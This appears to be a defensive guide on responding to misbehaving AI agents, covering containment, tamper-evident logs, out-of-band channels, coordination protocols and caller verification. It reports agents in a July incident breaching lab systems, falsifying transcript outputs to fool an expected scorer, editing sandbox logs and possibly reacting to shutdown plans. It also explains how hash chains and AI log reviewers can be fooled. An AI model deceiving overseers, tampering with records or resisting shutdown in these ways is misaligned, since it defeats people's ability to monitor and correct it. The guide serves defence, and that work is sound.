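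In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA calls for faster containment of these attacks (Eddy, 2026), although it sets no time limit and does not tell organisations to skip the investigation. It asks them to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. This should remove much of the hour that Roth describes.

CISA also wants organisations to send their logs to a separate, protected platform and to practise capturing evidence from memory and disks quickly. Because these measures preserve the evidence, responders can reverse the usual order and isolate the affected systems before working out the full extent of the intrusion. They may still miss a foothold, but an intruder who needs only minutes to take the data will probably have done so before they could find it.

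Surprise also helps defenders less against these tools. According to Zorz, the tools currently give up stealth for speed, and CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity. This makes attacks easier to detect, but an attacker who has already accepted the risk of being noticed loses little when defenders respond visibly.

The alert is better evidence of the threat than of the remedy, because it contains no figures on whether preapproved containment limited the damage. Even the evidence of the threat is incomplete. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Faster decisions will also produce more mistaken shutdowns. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes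 somebody at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Advance approval is of little use to that person unless somebody has already worked out which systems can be disconnected safely.

### What carries over to a misbehaving AI

The attackers in CISA's alert are people using AI agents. If the agents themselves are the problem, as they may be in the Friday case, most of what responders do against human intruders still applies, but the timing changes and "all access" includes more.

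| Step against a human intruder | Against a misbehaving AI agent |
|---|---|
| Assume the intruder reads email and chat | Still applies, and includes meeting notes, shared documents and any AI assistant that can open them |
| Move to an out-of-band channel | Still applies, though a familiar voice is weaker proof of identity |
| Keep ordinary traffic looking normal | Useful while responders gather, but a poor reason to let a dangerous agent run |
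| Establish the full extent | Still necessary, but much of it may have to follow containment |
| Remove all access at once | Still applies, and must cover every running copy as well as accounts and keys |

The first difficulty is that responders may have little time. The July agents took over machines at Hugging Face within hours, and an agent that has read a plan to stop it might react within minutes. Watching quietly for several days would therefore be reckless if the agent could do serious harm. A short period of secrecy is still valuable because it lets responders reach the people who control the machines and agree on when to act.

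Responders can lock a human intruder out of a network, but a lab can also shut down its own AI agents by halting the machines they run on, even before it knows every account the agents hold. Labs routinely start and stop agents, so an ordinary-looking pause might reveal less than a sudden round of password changes. A shutdown fails if a copy is running on somebody else's machines, and the lab may not know whether one is.

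Partial action is riskier when the agents have copies. If responders stop the agents one group at a time, those still running may notice and have time to react. Stopping every agent is not enough if their keys still work, because other agents may find and use those keys, as they did at OpenAI in July. Responders should therefore stop the agents and replace the keys in the same operation, and continue searching for other copies afterward.

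Microsoft noted that Lapsus$ could resemble ordinary users because it logged in with genuine credentials. When staff have given an AI agent access, investigators have to establish whether it used its permissions for something nobody asked it to do, which takes longer than establishing whether somebody broke in.

Removing that access may also stop work that the company depends on. Ideally the company has a list of what it granted, which should be easier to compile than a list of what a thief stole. CISA and its partners advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. At the lab in the Friday case, nobody remembers granting the administrator rights, so any such list is already wrong. If the engineer revoked only those rights, the agents might learn of the investigation while keeping other access that nobody has found. It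 would be safer to say nothing in the chat, reach the people who can halt all the agents, and remove the rights as part of the halt.

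## How can responders tell whether records and AI tools can be trusted?

Even if the engineer in the Friday case reaches the executives on a safe line, the executives will ask what the agents have done. The engineer has to answer from logs, which agents with administrator rights might also be able to change. An out-of-band call doesn't help if the engineer unknowingly repeats a false log entry.

Responders use several kinds of record. Logs list events such as logins. Transcripts show an agent's actions in order, sometimes with its reasoning. Dashboards summarise the current state, such as the number of agents running. If a dashboard wrongly shows zero, responders may end a shutdown while agents are still running.

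### Falsified transcripts in the July incident

Wijk and colleagues based their figure of roughly 7% on about 1,300 transcripts from the July attack. In at least 96 of them, an agent had falsified the record of what happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the result "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they found were small tests like this one and were obvious once somebody looked. The agents believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

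The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsifications, which they found only on their third visit to OpenAI. They think the true share is somewhat higher because the later search also missed some cases. They accept that ambitious tampering might leave no trace, but in that case they would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate skill. That argument is fair for the days they studied but weaker for the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

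Many agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own sandboxes. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system had recorded them. The 96 falsifications did reach the transcripts, because the agents had interfered with the information before that system received it.

### Protecting a record from later changes

The simplest defence is to keep a separate copy of the logs. Each machine immediately sends its log entries to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. An agent that later takes over the machine cannot change the entries already sent. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' work, credits Schneier and Kelsey with an early method for protecting entries made before an intruder took control. Neither approach helps with false entries that the machine sends after the takeover, or with entries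 it never sends.

A *hash chain* makes changes to a log visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each log entry's fingerprint depends on its contents, its number and the previous entry's fingerprint. The example below uses invented fingerprints, much shorter than real ones.

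| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:10 Agent logs in | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 22:14 Agent gains administrator rights | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 22:31 Agent opens the security chief's messages | a94b | 05d2 |

Suppose the agent later changes entry 2 to "Agent reads the calendar". The new text produces the fingerprint 3f60, which doesn't match the stored a94b. If the agent replaces a94b with 3f60, entry 3 still refers to a94b. The agent can fix that by recalculating entry 3, which changes entry 3's fingerprint from 05d2 to e817. The chain is then consistent again, so only someone who recorded 05d2 elsewhere can tell that it has changed.

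Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If entry 3 is deleted, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, so a checker has to know that there should be three. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a safety screen for AI systems that design genomes. To catch such deletions, the screen lets a checker compare the log with an entry count and the latest fingerprint, both stored somewhere else. Responders could copy both onto paper every hour.

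Adding a secret key to the calculation makes it harder for an attacker to repair the chain after altering it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain by altering it in five ways, 100 times each, and the checker detected every change. But the simulated attacker did not have the key, and an agent that controls the machine that stores the key may be able to use it.

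### A record that was false when written

None of these measures can ensure that an entry was true when it was logged. If the agent had arranged for entry 2 to read "Agent reads the calendar" from the start, the chain would have protected that false entry like any other. A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach it.

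Responders can find some false or missing entries by comparing records that different systems wrote. *Hearsay* (2026) applies this to the software that runs an AI agent and keeps its record. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply. If something appears only in this outside log, the software left it out of its own record, and if it appears only in the software's record, it was fabricated or rewritten. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues more generally that hash chains and signatures protect existing log entries, but checking for missing ones requires a record that the agent does not write.

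*Hearsay* makes the comparison automatically. This matters because readers who were only given the outside log answered questions about the agent's work no better than before, and most of what they cited from the log was the agent's own words. An outside log can prove that an agent wrote "I have given up my administrator rights", but responders still have to check the list of administrators to see whether that is true.

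It is better to confirm a fact through two independent sources. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps its own log, a permissions server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm and the gateway shows a delivery, but the server has no record of approval. The firm's claim that a person approved every such email is therefore false, whatever the agent's log contains. For a third email, the server's log for that hour is missing, so Zhao treats the question of whether it was approved as undecided. Responders should also treat gaps in records as undecided rather than assume that nothing happened.

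Independent evidence also helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials, server name and outside storage account in their investigations. Three matches made coincidence very unlikely. To reconstruct what happened, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine and compared them with logs from its own platform, according to the company's account, which Schneier quotes. The agents had full control of the outside machine, so its logs alone would have been weak evidence.

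Two routes for checking information are independent only if no single system can falsify both. Two dashboards that draw on the same log will agree even when the log is wrong. Accurate records can also mislead responders about who was responsible. May 2026 guidance from the NSA and other agencies, as reported by TechInformed, describes a person tricking a trusted agent into doing something that person could not do directly. The logs would correctly name the agent, and the action might look legitimate in every log.

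### Why responders need AI to read the records

People can compare a few entries by hand, but an incident with many agents produces too many to read. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own machines. The company advises other organisations to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident.

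AI can also help detect incidents sooner. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The president of METR told Congress that by October leading labs relied almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test; US agencies, however, caution against relying on it alone (CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026)).

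The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how unreliable AI help can be. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time. They still think that without AI they could not have done the work in the six days they had.

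GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. When an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other attacking agents had approved the change. The investigators did not catch either agent lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

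### Would another developer's model be safer?

A model from another developer would at least not be judging copies of itself. Responders could also access it without relying on the suspected system's developer, and it might have different blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a reason to choose a dissimilar one.

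The difference may be small, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points in that set and seven in another. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

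Checking records with a second AI model helps less when both models miss the same falsified entries. If each model misses 10% of falsified entries and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second model misses half of the entries the first missed, 5% will get past both.

These studies measured unintentional mistakes on tests, mostly by old models, so they can't show whether one model would deliberately hide another's misconduct. A hosted model may also refuse the work, and sending it the logs gives another company sensitive evidence. Any model may obey instructions that the suspected agents have left in the text it reads. And responders may not know which model to avoid. Hugging Face had not yet identified the model behind the attack when it chose GLM-5.2.

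On balance, another developer's model is a better choice than the suspected agents' own model if it is capable enough and already runs on machines those agents can't reach. Responders should use it to find relevant entries and ask it to cite the original record for every claim. If only the suspected agents' own model is available, responders can use it to search, but they should not conclude from an empty result that no relevant entries exist.

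### What a person should check by hand

Responders can't read 17,000 events during an emergency, but they can read the few that a decision depends on. They should use the original records and a second source, because asking the AI tool whether it is sure adds little. They should check the conclusions below this way because a mistake could leave an agent running or cause serious harm.

| Conclusion from an AI tool | What a person checks before acting on it |
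|---|---|
| The alert is false | The entries that caused it, and a record that the agents could not change |
| Every copy has stopped | The cloud provider's own list of running machines, and recent network traffic |
| This account belongs to an agent | Who created it, and whether the person it names recognises it |
| Another organisation is the source | Matching evidence from that organisation |
| It is safe to switch this system off | The judgement of the people who run it |

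Responders need less proof for a short, reversible pause than for an all-clear. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because uncertainty leads to a pause under this rule, an agent gains less by making the records unclear.

### When to leave a channel

Responders should stop using a channel for the incident if they see any of these signs:

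- An administrator account exists that nobody remembers creating, as at OpenAI in July.
- Credentials for the channel turn up among an agent's files.
- Someone denies sending a message that appears under their name, or a message that one person sent never reached another.
- Log entries disappear, or the log disagrees with its outside copy.
- An alert or ticket closes and nobody admits closing it.
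- The agents change course soon after responders discuss a plan that appears nowhere else.

Most of these warning signs have innocent explanations, such as a forgotten test account or a software fault. Responders can look into those after they have moved to another channel, since an unnecessary move does little harm. They should arrange the move without using the suspect channel, because announcing it there would reveal where they are going.

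Finding no signs is much weaker evidence than finding one. An agent with permission to read a chat can read it without changing any messages, and its access may look like ordinary work in the logs. Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that agents are reading their chat. If reading produces a visible sign 30% of the time, and nothing else produces one, then finding no sign lowers the chance only to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94). The engineer in the Friday case has already seen one of the signs on the list, so an uneventful hour in the company chat would be a poor reason to start using it again.

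## What can be guaranteed over a channel that an adversary controls?

The engineer in the Friday case may have no uncompromised channel left, or may be unable to tell whether a channel is compromised. Cryptographers routinely plan for the worst case, in which the adversary controls the whole network. Even then, two people with uncompromised devices can keep their messages secret and detect forgeries. But they can't guarantee that a message arrives, so they can never be certain that both will act on it.

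### The Dolev–Yao model

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives the standard description of such an adversary. The adversary carries every message, so it can read, drop, delay, redirect or replay any of them and invent new ones, but it cannot break the cryptography. It may also be an ordinary user of the network with its own keys, which fits a lab's AI agents well.

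In public-key cryptography, each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that party, and a private key, which decrypts it. Only the private key can produce the party's *digital signature*, which anyone with the public key can check.

An adversary can read well-encrypted messages without breaking the encryption if people use it carelessly, as an example from Dolev and Yao shows. Suppose the engineer sends the cloud provider an encrypted message with the sender's name on the outside. The provider confirms receipt by encrypting the same text for the person named there and sending it back. An adversary can intercept the original message, replace the engineer's name with its own and pass it on. The provider then encrypts the text for the adversary, which can read it. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part stops this attack. Because such mistakes are easy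 to make, responders should use an established messaging system rather than invent a procedure during an emergency.

| What responders want | What cryptography offers | What the adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot read the message | Encryption | See its length and when it was sent |
| The message is unaltered and from the named sender | A signature | Replay an old message |
| The message arrives | Nothing | Drop it |
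| The message arrives in time | Nothing | Delay it |
| Outsiders don't know who is talking to whom | Nothing by itself | Read the addresses that the network needs for delivery |

Some simple precautions narrow these gaps. A signed order to resume work from last month's drill still has a valid signature, but the recipient can reject it if every order carries a date, a number and the name of the incident. Numbering also reveals a missing message, but only when a later one gets through. An expiry time stops a provider from obeying a delayed order but doesn't prevent the delay. Responders can disguise who is talking by sending meaningless encrypted messages all day, though few organisations would do this.

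### When the adversary controls a device

These guarantees apply to keys, and someone other than a key's owner may be able to use it. An agent that controls the engineer's laptop can read messages at that endpoint and sign its own messages with the engineer's private key. The provider would find the signature valid and wrongly conclude that the engineer wrote the message. Keeping the private key on a separate device limits the damage, because the agent can't sign anything with the key after somebody unplugs the device.

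The list of public keys is another weak point. Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can tamper with it, but in the Friday case the lab's staff directory may supply the keys, and agents may administer the directory. If they replace an executive's public key with one of their own, the engineer's phone will encrypt the message for the agents. They can read it, encrypt it again for the executive and pass it on without either person noticing. The two could detect the swap by comparing a short code computed from their keys.

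### Why two parties can't be certain that both will act

Suppose the lab and its cloud provider each run some of the suspected agents. They want to stop all the agents at the same moment, because if only one side acts, it will warn the agents on the other. Each would rather wait than act alone. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described a problem of this kind in 1975, and Jim Gray presented the familiar military version in 1978. In his version, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*.

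The lab sends "Stop at 23:00". It can't know whether the message arrived, so it wants a reply before it commits. The provider replies "Agreed", but it can't know whether the reply arrived. If it didn't, the lab won't act, so the provider wants a confirmation too. The lab then can't know whether its confirmation arrived.

A short proof shows that no cleverer exchange gets around this:

1. Suppose a plan works. Whatever the adversary drops, either both sides act or neither does, and neither acts if no message gets through at all.
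2. Of all the exchanges that end with both sides acting, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrives in it, because of step 1.
3. Suppose the lab sent the last message to arrive. Now let the adversary drop that message and everything that either side sends afterwards.
4. The lab sees no difference, because it receives exactly the same messages as before. It therefore still acts.
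5. The provider must act too, because the plan never lets one side act alone.
6. Both sides have now acted with one message fewer, which contradicts step 2. The plan therefore can't exist.

The same argument applies if the provider sent the last message. Encryption and signatures don't solve this problem, because the adversary only needs to be able to drop messages. Even if it never drops one, the possibility that it might leaves both sides uncertain.

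*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the result in terms of what each side knows. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When the lab's first message arrives, the provider knows the plan. When the reply arrives, the lab knows that the provider knows it. Each further message adds one level, and no finite number of messages adds them all. Halpern and Moses proved that people can't act simultaneously without common knowledge, and can't attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed.

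People in one room avoid the problem because everyone hears the decision and sees the others hear it. Guaranteed delivery by a known deadline would also work, but an adversary that can drop messages removes that guarantee. According to an emptysqua.re review of the paper, coordinated attack is possible in a synchronous system, which has such deadlines, and impossible in an asynchronous one.

### What the two parties can do instead

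The proof rules out certainty, but most emergencies don't need it. The lab and the provider can accept a small risk of acting alone and try to reduce it. Repeating a message on the same channel helps against random faults but not against an adversary that drops every copy, so the lab and the provider should use different routes. If each of three routes has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If the routes share a login system, that chance could be close to 10%.

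Software can reduce the risk further by hiding the point at which the two sides commit. Suppose the lab picks a secret number from 1 to 10 at random and encrypts it in the first of 11 numbered messages. The two sides take turns, each sending the next message only when the previous one arrives. At a time stated in the first message, each side acts if the last message it received has a number at least as high as the secret one. If an adversary cuts off the exchange, the last message one side received is numbered one higher than the last the other received. Only one side acts if the secret number equals the higher of the two. The adversary can't see the secret number, so it has at most a one in ten chance of causing this. With 101 messages and a secret number up to 100, the chance is at most one in a hundred. The adversary can still prevent both sides from acting by dropping the first message.

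Another option is to fix a time beforehand. If the engineer and the provider's duty manager agree face to face to act at 02:00, they need no further messages, and they can ignore any that claim to cancel the plan. But they then can't respond to real news before 02:00. They should also go by their wristwatches, because computers usually set their clocks over a network.

The most robust option is to let one side act alone. The coordinated attack problem is hard because each side would rather do nothing than act by itself. If the provider can halt every machine the agents use, including those the lab would normally control, only one message has to get through. The lab can keep sending it by every available route until it sees the machines stop. This works only if the provider has the authority and the technical means to halt the machines, and if no copies of the agents are running elsewhere.

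### When one party's messages are false

Even when a channel works, the party at the other end may send false messages, perhaps because an agent controls its account. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this as the *Byzantine generals problem*. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

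The answer depends on whether a party can lie about what another party told it, as it can when messages are unsigned. In that case, Lamport and colleagues proved, the loyal parties can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so one traitor requires at least four parties and two require at least seven. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that the recipient knows who sent it.

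The case with three parties shows why. Suppose the lab tells its cloud provider and a government agency either to "stop" its agents or to "wait". If the order is "stop", the provider would disconnect machines and the agency would tell other companies to block the agents. After receiving the order, the provider and the agency ask each other what the lab said.

If the agency's account is sending false messages, the lab may tell the agency and the provider to stop, while the agency's account tells the provider that the lab said to wait. The provider has then received "stop" from the lab and "wait" from the agency's account. Since the lab is honest, the provider must stop.

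Now suppose the lab's messages are the false ones. The lab tells the provider to stop and the agency to wait, and the agency truthfully tells the provider that it was told to wait. The provider has heard the same messages as before, so it must again stop. The agency has heard "wait" from the lab and "stop" from the provider, as it would if the lab were honest and the provider were lying, so it must wait. The two honest parties therefore do opposite things. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the false party can keep its story consistent.

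Adding a fourth party, such as a second cloud provider, solves the problem. The lab sends its order to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three orders it has.

| Whose messages are false | First provider holds | Agency holds | Second provider holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's | stop, stop, wait | (does not matter) | stop, stop, wait | Both providers stop, as the lab ordered |
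| The lab's, which sends "wait" only to the second provider | stop, stop, wait | stop, stop, wait | stop, stop, wait | All three stop |

The second row works because the three honest parties pool the same orders, whatever the lab sent to each. They count a missing order as "wait".

The method takes nine messages with four parties and one traitor. With seven parties and two traitors it takes 156, which is easy for computers but impractical by telephone. Choosing four parties also assumes that they fail independently. If both cloud providers use the same compromised login service, both could send false messages, and four parties would be too few.

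With signatures, agreement is possible for any number of participants and traitors, so three parties are enough. The agency can no longer invent an order from the lab, because it can't forge the lab's signature. If the lab signs "stop" for the provider and "wait" for the agency, the two can exchange the signed orders, see the contradiction, and follow a default they chose earlier, such as a short pause.

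The parties can still agree on a false message, however. If agents have stolen the lab's signing key and send everyone the same signed all-clear, the provider and the agency will both accept it. To find the error, they need evidence from outside the exchange, such as the provider's own list of running machines. The adversary can also prevent agreement by dropping messages, whether or not they are signed.

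### Can responders still rely on the cryptography?

All these uses of encryption and signatures assume the adversary can't break them. In late 2026, AI systems gave people two separate reasons to re-examine that assumption.

The first concerns *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Organisations are moving to it because a large enough quantum computer would break current public-key methods. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack, found by its AI, on some lattice problems.

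The attack does not come close to breaking the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that it would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks would take far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. The result matters because it shows that one way of enlarging such systems adds less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards any easier to break. NIST (2026) assessed the research and said it remained confident in its standards.

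The second finding is more worrying for responders because it affects cryptography already in use. On 2 December, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed such discoveries. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

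Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected methods or said whether the discoveries weaken or completely break them.

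Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's advice on what to replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Schneier heard something similar from a source he considers reliable. The inference is plausible, but it may put too much weight on the NSA's list. The guidance doesn't say that the listed methods are weak, and none of them were approved for US national security systems anyway, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*.

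The NSA still accepts RSA, an older method, as a stopgap if its keys have at least 3,072 bits. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that RSA's security is thought to depend on. But according to Soghoian, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

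The engineer has much more to fear from a forged signature, which could cancel the shutdown that night, than from somebody recording encrypted messages now and decrypting them years later. The second is the main danger for most people, but the engineer's plan needs to stay secret only until the agents stop. An attack on an emergency order could therefore be disastrous if it takes an hour, but is harmless if it takes a year. Nobody has published which of these attacks the new findings allow.

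AI labs have particular reason for caution because their own unreleased models helped find the weaknesses, so the suspected agents could be running a model capable of finding them again. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. No public report describes an agent using such a weakness against anyone. Stealing keys and compromising devices are still much easier, and the July agents needed nothing more sophisticated.

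Responders should nevertheless move their emergency channels to post-quantum methods early. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, starting with critical ones. A US executive order gives agencies until 2030 to protect encryption keys on their most important systems and until 2031 to protect signatures. Those deadlines may shift, because NIST approved *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) in October and, according to Soghoian, was preparing a faster timetable within seven weeks. CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. It further recommends systems that let people replace a broken method quickly.

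### Keys exchanged in person and one-time pads

Responders who meet before an emergency and share a random secret key can avoid public-key methods, including those that the advice to migrate is meant to replace. Software can then use the key to encrypt messages and detect forgeries, and one short key is enough for a great many messages. The encryption still relies on mathematics that somebody might one day break.

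A *one-time pad* is a list of random letters, at least as long as the message, that two people share and use only once. Its security doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. To encrypt a message, the sender numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. With the pad QFBK, the word STOP becomes IYPZ. The recipient subtracts the same pad and gets STOP back.

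An adversary that sees IYPZ learns only the length of the word. The pad QFBK turns it into STOP, but the pad MYHG would turn it into WAIT, and every other four-letter word has a pad that would produce it. Since all pads are equally likely, the adversary can't pick out the right one, however much computing power it has. Reusing a pad destroys this protection, because comparing two messages encrypted with the same pad reveals information about both.

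The pad keeps a message secret but does not prevent tampering. Suppose an agent guesses that IYPZ means STOP. Without seeing the pad, it can subtract STOP, add WAIT and send the result, MFJD, which the recipient will decrypt as WAIT. To prevent this, the two people can also share a sheet with a separate random number for each possible order, and cross out the sheet after one use. If "stop" has the number 48213 and "wait" has a different five-digit number, an agent that sees 48213 has only a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the number for "wait". The recipient must treat a wrong number as an attack and limit the number of attempts.

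Unlike software, paper also lets people encrypt a message without typing it into a device. If the sender works out the letters with a pencil and reads them over the telephone, an agent that controls the telephone hears only random letters, as long as neither person reads the decrypted message aloud near it. The method is slow and easy to get wrong under stress, so it suits a one-line order but not a discussion of logs.

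The main difficulty is distributing and guarding the keys. Each pair of organisations needs its own set, so four organisations need six sets and twenty need 190. Somebody has to deliver them by hand, keep them away from cameras and office computers, and replace them when a copy goes missing or a keyholder leaves. A pad also runs out. Twenty messages of 200 letters use up 4,000 letters, and the next supply also has to be delivered by hand. For the lab in the Friday case, sharing a few sheets with its cloud provider would take little effort, but somebody would have had to deliver them before Friday.

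## How can people prove who they are and that an order is real?

If nobody delivered such sheets before Friday, the cloud provider's night desk has only the engineer's voice to go on. A familiar voice is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be, because software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and a lab's recorded meetings may give its AI agents hours of material.

### Cloned voices and faces

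In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how convincing cloned voices are. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two recorded answers each. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83.3% of trials. By comparison, the median listener heard the same person in 100% of trials with two genuine clips of one speaker, and in 11.1% of trials with two people who had similar voices. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were artificial, identified only 60.8% of the clones.

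The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners did not know the speakers. But knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone in 37% of cases.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found clones less convincing. Its 1,290 listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person in 59% of answers. But they correctly matched two genuine recordings of one speaker in only 69% of answers, so a night desk that rejected every doubtful voice would turn away many genuine callers. People also trust genuine speech less than they used to. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people recognised 64.1% of genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a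 similar test in 2021, while the success rate for fakes barely changed.

A suspicious listener has more ways to judge a voice on a live call than in a recording. In a small follow-up, Barrington and colleagues found that people judged unscripted speech more accurately than scripted speech, and they suggest asking a caller open questions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine AI voice systems from 2025. Judges who heard the recordings mistook the systems for humans in only 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong.

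Those systems were general assistants, and newer ones may do better. An impostor can also speak in person and use software only to change their voice. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (Lasa, Alobera and López, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group does this to test its clients' staff. NCC Group concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the people it called to notice that the voice was fake.

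Video is weaker evidence of identity than it seems. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed people silent five-second videos of speakers, and the viewers identified 52.6% of the AI-generated ones, close to guessing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup joined a video meeting with impostors posing as the chief financial officer and other senior executives, and sent them about HK$200 million in 15 transfers, according to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026). Seeing several familiar faces on a call is no better proof than seeing one, because a single adversary can fake them all.

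Software can check a live face better than people can. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) ran 108 live sessions, two-thirds of them with a swapped face, and asked participants to make random gestures such as turning the head. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector scored 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 across the gestures. Covering part of the face with a hand made one of the two face-swapping tools harder to detect, so an improvised test like this could mislead. The study had only six participants.

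Impostors already use these methods on governments. The FBI warned in May 2025 that somebody was imitating senior US officials. In July, Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) reported that one impostor's targets included foreign officials. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors send a text or an AI-generated voice message and almost immediately propose moving to an encrypted app. An honest engineer who distrusts the company chat would propose the same thing, so colleagues need a way to check that request too. People ran all these deceptions, but an AI agent with the same tools could attempt them.

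### Ways to check a caller

The simplest check is a *call-back*. The provider's duty manager notes the caller's name, hangs up and dials that person's number from a paper list. The number shown on an incoming call proves little because it is easy to forge, according to NCC Group's *The rising threat of vishing attacks and deepfakes*. A call-back fails if the adversary controls the phone that rings or has redirected its calls. It also fails if the manager takes the number from the suspicious message or from a directory the agents can edit.

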